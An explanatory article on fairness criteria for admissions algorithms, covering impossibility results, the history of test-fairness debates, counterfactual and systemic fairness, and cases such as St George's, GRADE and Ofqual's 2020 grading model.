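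Chouldechova shows that precision and the two error rates are tied together by the base rate, p. As a share of all applicants in a group, the true positives are p × (1 − FNR) and the false positives are (1 − p) × FPR. Precision fixes the ratio between them, since there must be (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Rearranging gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2, the two groups in the pool must have these false positive rates:

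Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20

Group B: 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05

A more sophisticated model could not close this gap while keeping precision and the false negative rate at those same values for both groups. If the university required a false positive rate of 5% for both groups and kept precision at 80%, group A's false negative rate would have to rise to 80%, and the university would reject 40 of the group's 50 capable applicants.

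Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, keeping high-risk ratings equally accurate made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

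Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related theorem about scores, which applies before anyone chooses a cutoff. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration holds within each group.
- People who would succeed have the same average score in each group.
- People who would not succeed have the same average score in each group.

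In the pool, applicants who would graduate average 0.68 in both groups. Those who would not graduate average 0.32 in group A and 0.08 in group B, so the last condition fails.

If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p, the share of its applicants who would succeed. Let x be the average score of those who would succeed and y the average score of those who wouldn't. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, so y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if x is 1 and y is 0, meaning the model predicts every result perfectly.

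The conflict therefore disappears in only two cases, perfect prediction and equal base rates. When base rates are equal, a model can meet all three conditions but may not. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a model can come close to meeting all three only if the data come close to one of the two cases. Their result applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

The size of the conflict depends partly on which outcome the university chooses to predict. When precision and false negative rates are equal across two groups, the ratio of their false positive rates equals the ratio of their odds of success, p/(1 − p). If 50% of one group and 20% of the other succeed, that ratio is 4. If the university instead predicted an outcome that 90% of one group and 85% of the other achieve, the ratio would be about 1.6.

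### The earlier dispute over test fairness

American psychologists argued about the same problem in the 1960s and 1970s, after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prompted questions about whether selection tests discriminated. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) compares the psychologists' definitions of fairness with those in machine learning and finds that several are identical.

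T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, proposed in 1968 that a test is biased against a group if it consistently predicts lower results than the group's members go on to achieve. This standard is close to calibration. To check for bias, a researcher fits one line that predicts college grades from test scores for all students, then looks for groups whose grades are consistently above or below it. Cleary did this at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence that the SAT was biased against Black students. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades than Black students went on to earn.

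Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that equal prediction could still leave a group with too few places. Under Thorndike's alternative, each group should receive places in proportion to the number of its members who would succeed. The ratio of the two numbers should be equal across groups:

(TP + FP)/(TP + FN) = (1 − FNR)/PPV

Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The invented pool happens to meet both standards, since each group gets as many places as it has potential graduates. The example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is more typical. Its scores are calibrated, but the false negative rates for the two groups are 28.2% and 52.6%. One group gets 98 places for every 100 members who would succeed, and the other gets 69.

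Thorndike was willing to use different cutoffs for different groups to correct this. In the same example, lowering the second group's cutoff to 0.3 brings both of its error rates to about 27%, close to the first group's. Chouldechova's identity implies that precision in the second group would then be only about 54%. US law also limits the use of separate cutoffs by race, and Xiang and Raji (2019) warn in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* that statistical criteria often misrepresent the legal concepts behind them.

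In 1971 Richard Darlington expressed both standards as correlations and proved that they conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group membership. These are essentially the same two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found 45 years later. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal opportunity under another name, and Robert Linn described equal precision without endorsing it.

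Research on statistical definitions of fairness largely stopped after 1976. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this partly to the realisation that each formula contains a value judgement that statistics cannot settle. Cleary asked whether the test was accurate, which a testing company can investigate without knowing who will use it. Thorndike asked how a particular college should share out its places. A college could accept Cleary's evidence about the SAT and still reject a policy of admitting the highest scorers.

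### Results that nobody observes

A university can't calculate most of these quantities, because it never learns how rejected applicants would have done. In the pool, it would see that 40 of the 50 students it admitted from group A graduated, and 16 of the 20 from group B. It could confirm that precision was equal and check calibration at 0.8, but it couldn't check calibration at the lower scores.

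The false negative rate depends on how many rejected applicants would have graduated. Without that information, anywhere from none to all 80 of the rejected applicants in group B might have graduated, so the group's false negative rate could be anywhere from 0 to 83%. For group A the range is 0 to 56%. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because its denominator includes rejected applicants who would not have graduated. It could be between 17% and 100% for group A and between 5% and 100% for group B. Equal opportunity may be the most appealing criterion for admissions, but universities can't tell from their ordinary records whether a model meets it.

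Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, argues against using tools that predict how well applicants will do. In NYU's *Should colleges use AI in admissions?*, she argues that colleges can't check whether such tools work.

Some universities avoid the gap in results for rejected applicants by using past admissions decisions as the label, since every applicant has one. But an "error" then only means that the model's output differed from the earlier readers' decision. A university could instead follow rejected applicants' results at other universities, although courses and grading standards differ and some applicants enrol nowhere. The most direct evidence would come from admitting a small random sample of applicants from below the cutoff. This would use places that could go to applicants above the cutoff, and it would provide little evidence about those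 with the lowest scores unless the sample included them.

### Similar treatment for similar applicants

Group criteria concern averages, so a model can meet them and still treat two nearly identical people very differently. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness as a remedy in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). They assume a measure d(x, y) of how different two applicants are for the purpose at hand. The difference between the applicants' chances of each outcome must be no larger than that distance. For a decision to admit or reject, this means:

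|P(admit x) − P(admit y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of admission may differ by at most 10 percentage points. A fixed cutoff generally breaks this rule. For example, a cutoff of 0.80 rejects an applicant who scores 0.79 and admits one who scores 0.80, though they are almost the same. To comply, a university could raise the chance of admission gradually with the score and draw lots among applicants in the middle. A single lottery that gave everyone the same chance would also comply, so the rule ensures consistency but not good selection. Researchers who test models usually use a consistency score instead, which compares each applicant's decision with those of the most similar applicants.

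Treating similar applicants similarly requires a measure of similarity, and people disagree about what that should be. Suppose one applicant scores 1400 on the SAT at a school where the average is 1350, and another scores 1300 at a school where it is 1000. A measure based on raw scores puts the first applicant ahead, while one based on the school's average puts the second well ahead. American admissions officers disagree about whether holistic review means judging applicants against their schools. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that the rule only compares similar applicants, so it offers little guidance on how to treat very different ones.

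The choice of similarity measure can also remove the apparent conflict between individual and group fairness. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) presents a hypothetical admissions panel that concludes that applicants from one group face more adversity outside their control. The panel could set a target for the group, or adjust its similarity measure so that an applicant who achieved slightly less against greater obstacles counts as equal to one who achieved more. The remaining disagreement is about which circumstances applicants are responsible for.

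Comparing applicants of equal ability can avoid the need to specify a distance. Garg, Li and Monachou (2026), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, define individual fairness as an equal chance of admission for equally skilled applicants from different groups. They can do this because they invent the applicants and know their true skill. In their model, both groups have the same distribution of skill, but the university has less reliable information about one group, perhaps because it doesn't know that group's schools or recommenders.

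A university that makes the best use of unreliable information will pull its estimates towards the average. Suppose two groups have equal base rates, and one applicant from each looks two standard deviations better than average on paper. If the evidence is 80% reliable for the more familiar group and 50% reliable for the less familiar one, the best estimates of the applicants' skill are 1.6 and 1.0 standard deviations above average. The scores are calibrated, because both estimates are correct on average for people with such files. But at a selective university, outstanding applicants from the less familiar group will be less likely to get in than equally able applicants from the other.

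A test score can help some applicants by adding reliable evidence, but requiring a test excludes those who can't afford or access it. In simulations that Garg and colleagues calibrated to records from the University of Texas at Austin, dropping the test improved academic merit, diversity and individual fairness together in some settings and worsened all three in others.

### Changing an applicant's race in a causal model

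Leaving race out of a model does not remove its influence, because grades and test scores may reflect how people have treated an applicant. Matt Kusner and colleagues address this in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) by asking what the model would have predicted if the same person had been of a different race. For an applicant with record x and race a, a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if:

P(Ŷ(a) = y given x, a) = P(Ŷ(b) = y given x, a)

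Here Ŷ(b) is the prediction the model would have made if the applicant's race had been b, including every effect of that change on grades and test scores.

Kusner and colleagues apply this to a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from undergraduate grades and law school entrance test scores. They draw a causal diagram in which race and sex influence all three. In one version, they predict each student's undergraduate grades and test score from race and sex alone, then keep only the difference between the prediction and the actual result. A student who scored five points above the average for people of the same race and sex gets credit for the five points, whatever that average was. Another version uses the grades and test score to infer a hidden quantity, "knowledge", which the diagram assumes to be independent of race and sex.

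Both versions lose some accuracy compared with a model that uses all the data. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) reduces this loss of accuracy on the records of Black and white students in the same survey. Its method has a typical error of 1.054 on the standardised grade scale, compared with 1.086 for the knowledge-based method. A competing method has an error of 1.052, but its remaining unfairness is about ten times as high.

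All of these results depend on the diagram. Subtracting group averages is right only if race and sex caused the entire average difference, and the survey can't confirm that. It covers students who had already been admitted to law school, so the admissions process may have created or hidden some of the differences. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), which defends the approach, accepts that experiments with a wrong causal model are meaningless.

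A deeper objection is that a researcher cannot change a person's race and leave everything else about them the same. An applicant's race may have affected where the family could live, which school the applicant attended, and how teachers and the police behaved. If all of this changes too, it is hard to say in what sense the result is the same applicant, but holding it fixed reduces race to something like skin colour. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) attributes that criticism to the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, and cites Lily Hu's argument that any causal theory of race involves moral and political judgements.

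The objection is weaker against narrower tests. A researcher can change the name on an application and see whether the score changes. This measures the model's response to a signal of race without imagining a different life for the applicant. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) instead holds race fixed and examines what else about the applicant's circumstances would have had to differ for the outcome to change. On the law school data, this approach can lead to different conclusions about which model is preferable.

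### Fairness across many colleges

Applicants usually apply to several colleges, and many care most about getting into at least one. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that even when each college treats similar applicants similarly, those applicants can have dissimilar chances of getting into at least one.

Suppose that two applicants are 0.1 apart, and that every college gives one of them a 20% chance and the other a 10% chance. Each college complies with the rule. If both applicants apply to seven colleges, about the average on the Common App, and the decisions are independent, their chances of at least one offer are:

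1 − 0.8⁷ = 79%

1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%

If colleges decide independently, an applicant with a 10% chance at each of seven colleges has a 52% chance of at least one offer, while an applicant with a 20% chance at each has a 79% chance. The gap between them grows from 10 points at each college to 27 points overall. It would eventually shrink if they applied to many more colleges, because both would be almost certain of an offer. The first applicant could also raise the total from 52% to 77% by sending 14 applications instead of seven, so applicants who can afford more fees have an advantage that no single college can see in its own data.

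Financial constraints can also make admissions unfair. In an example based on one of Dwork and Ilvento's, a college has 100 places and needs at least half of its students to pay full fees. Fifty applicants can pay and 250 equally able applicants can't. The college must admit all 50 who can pay, which leaves 50 places for the others and gives them a one in five chance. An applicant may also be unable to accept an offer without enough financial aid, so admissions and aid processes that are each fair can be unfair in combination.

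Colleges that rank applicants the same way create a further risk. If two colleges each make offers to 20% of a group, 36% of the group will get at least one offer when the decisions are independent, but only 20% will when the rankings are identical. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) shows that inequity can arise purely from the interaction of colleges, even when none of them discriminates. Colleges that buy the same scoring model could produce this effect without knowing it.

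Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad (2023), in *Systemic Fairness*, propose measuring fairness separately for each organisation and for the whole system. They simulate 1,000 borrowers and compare how often creditworthy people from each group succeed with a single lender and across all lenders. *Systemic Fairness and College Admissions*, a 2026 paper in the INFORMS Journal on Computing, extends the question to universities. Measuring system-wide fairness in practice would require colleges to share applicants' results.

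Colleges' policies also affect one another. Garg and colleagues find that whether a university should require a test depends on whether its competitor does, because students consider both universities when deciding which tests to take. A college's policies can also affect students after graduation. *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a model in which a college can fully equalise later job opportunities only if it does not report grades to employers.

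### Fixing the rules before decisions are made

Most fairness criteria test a model's results. Jung-Ah Lee (2025) argues in *A Mechanism-Based Planning Framework for Equitable and Merit-Preserving University Admissions* that universities should instead publish a complete rule in advance and leave no room for discretion afterwards.

Under Lee's rule, the university first fills its ordinary places by raw score. The score of the last person admitted becomes the threshold. Applicants from the poorer half of the population then receive a correction:

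correction = α × (0.5 − S)

S is the applicant's position in the national distribution of socioeconomic status, from 0 to 1, and policymakers choose the number α. If α is 10, an applicant at the tenth percentile gains four points. Anyone whose corrected score reaches the threshold gets an additional place, so no one admitted on raw scores loses their place.

Lee tested the rule on the mathematics scores of 6,377 Korean 15-year-olds in PISA 2022, an international school assessment, and treated the top tenth as admitted. With α set at 5, 10 or 15, the rule added between four and nine people to the roughly 640 in that group. It displaces no one only because the correction is small and the university can create extra places. At a medical school with a fixed number of training posts, each person added would take a place from someone else.

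The choice of α is political, even if the university publishes it. Lee bases α on a modest fraction of the gap in scores between richer and poorer students, but someone must still decide how much of the gap to correct. Publishing α would at least let applicants know before they applied what the university had chosen. Darlington suggested a similar approach in 1971, in which an institution would state how much it valued admitting members of a disadvantaged group and then choose the selection method that best served that aim.

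## How do admissions models reproduce past discrimination?

Models that learn from past applicants get their weights from records of how a university treated those applicants. If the treatment was unfair, a model can repeat it even though nobody chose to include it. This makes such models harder to challenge than a number like α that policymakers publish, because applicants can see what the published number does and object to it.

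### Five routes into a model

Admissions models reproduce past discrimination most directly through the labels they are trained to predict. Suppose a university's readers took 10 points off every applicant from group B, and the university trains a model to predict readers' scores. The more accurately the model predicts those scores, the closer it will come to taking off 10 points too. Testing it on applications held back from training won't expose the problem, because the test measures agreement with the same readers.

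Labels can also contain preferences for groups that have faced discrimination. Puelz (2026), in *Racial Preferences at a Texas Medical School*, analysed more than 11,000 applications to Texas Tech's medical school for 2021 and 2022. The school favoured African American and Hispanic applicants over white and Asian applicants with similar academic records. The analysis covers only grades, test scores and a situational judgement test, so differences in other parts of the applications could explain part of the gap. A model trained on those decisions would learn the preference.

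The second route is through proxies, which are inputs related to group membership. If a model has these, deleting group membership itself doesn't remove the 10-point penalty. Suppose group B makes up 80% of applicants from school X and 10% of those from school Y. Among equally strong applicants, readers' scores will average 8 points too low at X and 1 point too low at Y. A model given the school but not the group will score X's applicants 7 points below Y's. Applicants from group A at school X now lose points too, although readers never marked them down, while applicants from group B at school Y avoid most of the penalty.

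A model trained on past admissions decisions could reproduce part of a racial gap without any data on race, for example by learning to favour the children of alumni. In *The Disparate Impacts of College Admissions Policies on Asian American Applicants*, Grossman, Tomkins and colleagues (2023) studied 685,709 applications to selective American colleges. They estimate that Asian American applicants had 28% lower odds of getting into at least one of these colleges than white applicants with similar test scores, grades and activities. This was partly because the colleges favoured the children of alumni, who were more than twice as likely to get in as others with the same test score. Among high scorers, white applicants were almost six times as likely as South Asian applicants to be children of alumni. The researchers inferred who was admitted from where high schools sent final transcripts, a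 method they found accurate when checked against enrolment records.

A third problem arises when the same input measures one group less well than another. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, give the example of teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for some pupils because of racial bias. A model that treats everyone's letters alike will underrate those pupils. Unequal access to a test can have a similar effect. Garg and colleagues prove, in a model of test requirements, that dropping a test makes the admitted class more diverse only if the disadvantaged group's access to it falls below a certain level. Above that level, the group gains more from the information in the scores than it loses from limited access to the test.

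Small groups also provide little data, so estimates about them are less precise. If half of a group succeeds, an estimate of its success rate has a standard error of 1 percentage point when based on 2,500 people and 10 points when based on 25. Training usually minimises the average error across all applicants, so a model can predict badly for a small group and still look accurate overall.

Finally, the applicant pool may change after a model is trained. *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) describes a selective, engineering-focused university where 92% of applicants sent test scores in 2019–20 and an average of 67% did so after the university made them optional. Applicants from low-income families made up 26% of the pool in the three years of data used for training and 32% in the following year. A missing score meant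 something different before and after the policy changed, so a model trained on both periods may handle it incorrectly. If a university later retrains a model on decisions that the model influenced, the model's earlier mistakes can become training labels.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's, in London, began using an admissions program decades before most universities considered one. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* describes how Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean, started writing it in the 1970s. Assessors were rejecting about three-quarters of the 2,500 annual applicants based on their written applications alone. About 70% of those interviewed received an offer, so the first screening decided most outcomes. Franglen, himself an assessor, hoped the program would save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors.

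Franglen studied how the assessors made their choices and adjusted the program until it matched them. *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that by 1979 the program's results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth.

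A non-European name changed an applicant's score by 15 points, and being female changed it by an average of three. IEEE Spectrum describes these changes as deductions, but a first-hand account by Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, implies that the program added the points and that a low score was better. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that he found an administrator, William Evans, entering applications one day in November 1986. Evans changed the details of one applicant at Collier's request. The applicant scored 19 as a white man and would have got an interview, but scored 37 as a non-white woman with the same record and would have been rejected. The 18-point difference equals the two penalties combined.

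Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of roughly 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The Commission chose not to serve a formal notice on the school, which had cooperated fully. St George's tried to contact the people affected and offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

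Franglen's program did what its designer intended. It was consistent, applying the same penalties to everyone, and it reproduced the assessors' judgments. Before 1979, an applicant with a non-European name might have reached an assessor who didn't share the panel's prejudice. The program removed that chance when it removed the variation between assessors.

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the screening program at St George's introduced no new bias. The school had a better record than most London medical schools: 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with only 5% at Westminster Medical School. Schools where people did all the screening may therefore have discriminated more, though nobody could be sure without knowing who had applied to each one.

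### GRADE at the University of Texas at Austin

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a model called GRADE to help screen doctoral applicants from 2013 to 2019. Its developers, Waters and Miikkulainen (2013), trained it on 1,467 applications from the previous four years, using the committee's decisions as labels. GRADE estimated the chance that the committee would admit each new applicant and converted this to a score from 0 to 5, the scale that human reviewers used.

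One of its most heavily weighted inputs was the past success of applicants from the same university. GRADE started from this estimate:

estimated admission rate = (a + number admitted) / (a + b + number of applicants)

The constants a and b set a starting rate for universities with little or no history. Suppose a is 1 and b is 9, so a university with no history gets a rate of 10%. If the department had admitted 8 of 20 applicants from a university, that university's rate would be 9/30, or 30%. If it had admitted none of the 20, the rate would be 1/30, or about 3%. GRADE put the estimate on a logarithmic scale before using it, but an applicant's score still depended partly on how the committee had treated earlier applicants from the same university. The department also surveyed its faculty to classify universities as "elite", "good" or "other".

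GRADE reduced recommendation letters to patterns of words. Terms such as "best", "award" and "research" predicted admission, while "good", "class" and "programming" predicted rejection. Waters and Miikkulainen say these associations partly reflected the faculty's preference for research potential over technical ability. They left out personal statements, which had not improved the predictions.

In 2013 the department had 588 applicants, and GRADE placed 27 at the top, 148 in the middle and 413 at the bottom. Reviewers had to read only the middle group in full. For the others, they checked the model's score against information it could not use, such as publications and awards, and could accept the score if they agreed with it. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that this cut reviewing time by 74%. GRADE predicted 87.1% of decisions correctly, but a model that rejected everyone would have been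 right about 84.4% of them. GRADE was much better at identifying clear rejections than at predicting the committee's choices among applicants in the middle.

GRADE's developers tested for discrimination by giving the model each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin. It assigned all three a weight of zero, and the developers concluded that the department's decisions rested on academic merit.

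The test can't support that conclusion. GRADE's training method penalised every weight, so it gave zero weight to any input that added little information beyond the others. Only 58 of its 427 inputs kept a nonzero weight. If an applicant's university and letters already carried information about ethnicity, ethnicity itself would have added little. The training penalty also tends to remove inputs that concern few people, because accounting for even a large effect on a small group barely improves average accuracy. A zero weight does make a large, direct penalty like the one at St George's less likely.

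Inside Higher Ed reported in December 2020 that critics had raised the problem of proxies, suggesting that GRADE might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities. Recommenders also tend to describe female students as "caring" more often than "assertive". Manish Raghavan, who researches algorithmic bias, was surprised that nobody appeared to have compared GRADE's scores across demographic groups.

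The criticism spread on social media just as the developers were due to present GRADE to physicists at the University of Maryland. During the talk, the department tweeted that it had phased GRADE out because it was aware such systems could encode bias. The university then told The Register that the system had become too difficult to maintain (*Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI*, 2020). Risto Miikkulainen, one of the developers, said that as far as they could measure, the process "did not add biases". Even if so, a model can preserve a committee's bias without adding to it. Without scores by group, outsiders can't tell whether GRADE disadvantaged anyone.

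### England's 2020 grading algorithm

St George's and GRADE each affected applicants to one institution, but in 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set grades for almost a whole year group. Most English university offers depend on A-levels, the exams pupils sit at about 18. When the government cancelled exams because of COVID-19, schools submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual considered the teachers' grades too generous overall, and in larger classes it replaced them with grades that depended on the school's past results.

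For each subject at each school, the model first calculated what share of pupils should receive each grade:

share = C + r × (q − p)

C is the share of the school's pupils who received that grade in recent years. The letter q is the share expected this year given the pupils' earlier exam results, and p is the equivalent figure for the school's past pupils. The letter r is the proportion of pupils with earlier results on record.

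Suppose 10% of a school's past pupils got the top grade, A*, and every pupil has earlier results on record, so r is 1. If those earlier results predict A*s for 16% of this year's pupils and 12% of past pupils, the school's share of A*s is 10% + (16% − 12%) = 14%. In a year group of 50, the seven pupils whom teachers ranked highest would get an A*, and the eighth could not, however good their work. If nobody at the school had recently got an A* and this year's pupils had earlier results similar to past pupils', nobody would get one in 2020 either. A pupil's own earlier results affected the calculation only as part of the year group's results.

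Classes of five or fewer were too small for the model, so their pupils kept the grades their teachers had given them. Pupils in slightly larger classes received a mixture of the teacher's grade and the model's. Having little data usually harms small groups, but here it helped them because the model lowered many pupils' grades. Private schools benefited because they have more small classes. The share of entries graded A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2.0 points at comprehensive schools.

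Pupils received their results on 13 August, and about 39% of grades were lower than those teachers had submitted. Many applicants lost university places as a result. Ofqual found that the gaps between social and ethnic groups were similar to those in earlier years and said it had no evidence that the process had introduced bias. But Ofqual had designed the model to reproduce earlier patterns, so similar gaps did not show that those patterns were fair. Similar gaps between groups also did not help an exceptional pupil at a school with poor past results.

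Four days later, the government let pupils keep their teachers' grade wherever it was higher. This also had drawbacks. The share of A-level entries graded A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and universities had to find room for many more applicants who had met their offers. Teachers can also be biased, and the grades they gave had no external check.

### Does deleting race help?

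If models repeat past discrimination by race, the obvious remedy is to remove race from the inputs. American universities have also had a legal reason to do so since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023. Lee, Harvey and colleagues tested removing race with 59,833 applications to the engineering-focused university. They trained models to predict admission from three years of decisions, then used them to rank the 15,540 applicants from the fourth year. The university wanted to read the top fifth first, so the researchers compared who ranked there with and without the model's 12 inputs describing race and ethnicity.

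| Top fifth of applicants | Race included | Race removed |
|---|---|---|
| Under-represented minorities | 53% | 20% |
| Low-income | 31% | 26% |
| First in family to attend college | 27% | 26% |
| Average test percentile, if submitted | 97.0 | 97.8 |
| Actually admitted or waitlisted | 47% | 49% |

Removing race cut the share of under-represented minorities (Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander applicants) in the top fifth by 62% and raised test results by roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. Removing all 29 inputs outside an applicant's control, including race, sex, family income and parental education, reduced the minority share further to 15% and the low-income share to 16%, with no better academic results than removing race alone.

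Removing race also made individual results less stable. The researchers trained each model 1,000 times on random resamples of the same data and counted an applicant's result as consistent if at least 97.5% of the versions agreed. With race included, only 9% of applicants were consistently in the top fifth, and 31% had results that depended on the sample. Without race, the figures were 5% and 42%.

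The university considered race in its original decisions, and 51% of the applicants it admitted in the test year were from under-represented minorities. The model with access to race learned to reproduce that preference. Removing race left the minority share at 20%, slightly above the 16% in the whole applicant pool. People who think the original decisions compensated for unequal opportunities will see this change as a return to unfairness, while people who think those decisions discriminated against white and Asian applicants will see it as a correction. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that using past decisions as labels effectively treats those decisions as correct. They also measured the order in which staff would read applications, but had to assume that this order affects who gets in.

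The size of the effect probably differs at other colleges. Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria (2025), in *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit*, modelled admissions decisions from 2012 to 2020 at colleges across the full range of selectivity and found that the effects of race and testing policies on the admitted class vary with how selective a college is.

Universities may also respond to a ban on considering race by giving more weight to permitted factors. *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets* examines the University of California, Los Angeles, which could not consider race but faced protests over low minority enrolment, and adopted holistic review in 2006. The minority share of admitted students rose by about 3 percentage points, but the change mainly affected which applicants got in within each racial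 group. Redesigning a model's inputs to restore diversity could have the same effect.

### Using race to improve predictions

Including race can also help a model interpret the other inputs. Suppose two applicants from group B have these results:

| | Test | Letter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant P | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Applicant Q | 70 | 84 | 77 |

Suppose tests and teachers' letters are equally informative for most applicants, but the letters reveal little about the ability of applicants from group B. Applicants P and Q are both from group B. P has the higher test score, but Q's letters are stronger by a wider margin. A model that ignores group membership weighs tests and letters equally, so it prefers Q. A model that knows the group can learn to rely mainly on the test for group B, and it will prefer P. So even a university that wanted to admit more people from group B would choose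 the wrong ones if its model ignored group membership.

In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan compared a model that included race with one that left it out. They used a federal survey that followed Americans from eighth grade in 1988 into adulthood, and predicted from high school records which Black and white students would earn good college grades. For any given share of Black students in the admitted class, the model that included race selected students who went on to earn better grades. They conclude that a university concerned with fairness should make the most accurate predictions it can and then decide how to use them, for example by setting different cutoffs for different groups.

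The 2018 result depends on setting different cutoffs by race. If Black students in the training data earned lower grades than white students with similar records, a model that includes race will lower its predictions for Black applicants. With a single cutoff, it may then admit fewer of them than a model that ignores race. Since American universities can no longer set different cutoffs by race, the result offers them little practical help with admissions.

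Universities use predictive scores to advise enrolled students, and scores that take race into account have already caused controversy. The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops Race from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) describes Navigate, software used by more than 500 institutions. Several large universities included race as a predictor, and the software disproportionately labelled Black students "high risk". Experts told The Markup that such labels can lead advisers to steer students away from mathematics and science. Texas A&M removed the scores from its advisers' screens and asked the supplier for new models.

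### Correcting unequal errors

Models can make different mistakes about different groups even when they are trained to predict graduation, which admissions readers don't decide. In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of model on a national survey of American students to predict who would complete a bachelor's degree, then compared the models' errors across groups.

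| | Graduated, but model predicted failure | Did not graduate, but model predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% |
| White | 12% | 65% |
| Asian | 6% | 73% |

If a university used such predictions to choose applicants, it would overlook capable Black and Hispanic applicants more often and be far more likely to admit white and Asian applicants who were mistakenly predicted to graduate. Some imbalance is unavoidable when graduation rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, so the gaps alone don't prove that the data were biased, but the errors would still put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

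The researchers tried two standard types of correction. Preprocessing changes the data before training, for instance by giving more weight to Black students who graduated. In-processing changes what the model tries to achieve during training. A common version minimises:

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The gap could be the difference in false negative rates, and λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to reduce it. In-processing generally worked better across models, but neither approach eliminated the disparities. Preprocessing may be weaker because the model can still rebuild much of the original pattern from proxies. In-processing targets the gap directly, but closing one gap can widen another. Gándara and colleagues also suggest telling the people who use the predictions which groups a model tends to underestimate, so they can account for this.

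Both types of correction require data on race during training, though the finished model doesn't have to use an applicant's race. Neither type can fix biased labels, such as the assessors' gradings that the St George's program copied.

### Is discrimination easier to detect in an algorithm?

Kleinberg and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove. People who discriminate may lie about their reasons or not know them, but an investigator can change one fact about an applicant and run the algorithm again. If the university has kept its records, the investigator can also examine the training data and the outcome that the designers chose to predict, and work out how much of a gap between groups comes from the data, from the choice of outcome, and from real differences in applicants' preparation. Kleinberg and colleagues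 warn that without regulation requiring universities to keep the data and let others examine it, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

The St George's case supports the technical part of this argument. Collier's experiment took a few minutes and measured how heavily the school penalised applicants for their race and sex. Because the program had copied the assessors, the result was also evidence about them. Nobody could have run the same experiment on a selection meeting by repeating it with the same applicant under a different name.

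Showing the same thing about human selectors took far more work. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995) followed 6,901 people who had applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were less likely to get in even after the researchers accounted for qualifications, and having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. This points to discrimination by people reading names on forms, but the study could not determine what would have happened to a particular applicant under another name.

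But at St George's, nobody stopped the discrimination even though it could be detected. A senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. When staff questioned the rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make little difference. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and a manager told Evans to keep them confidential, partly so that Collier wouldn't hear of them. Collier sent the dean four letters asking how the school chose its students and received one reply, which didn't answer the question. The program screened every applicant for four years before Collier found out about it by chance while walking past an open door. The Commission criticised staff who had not found out what the program contained, and recommended that no one have sole responsibility for any stage of selection.

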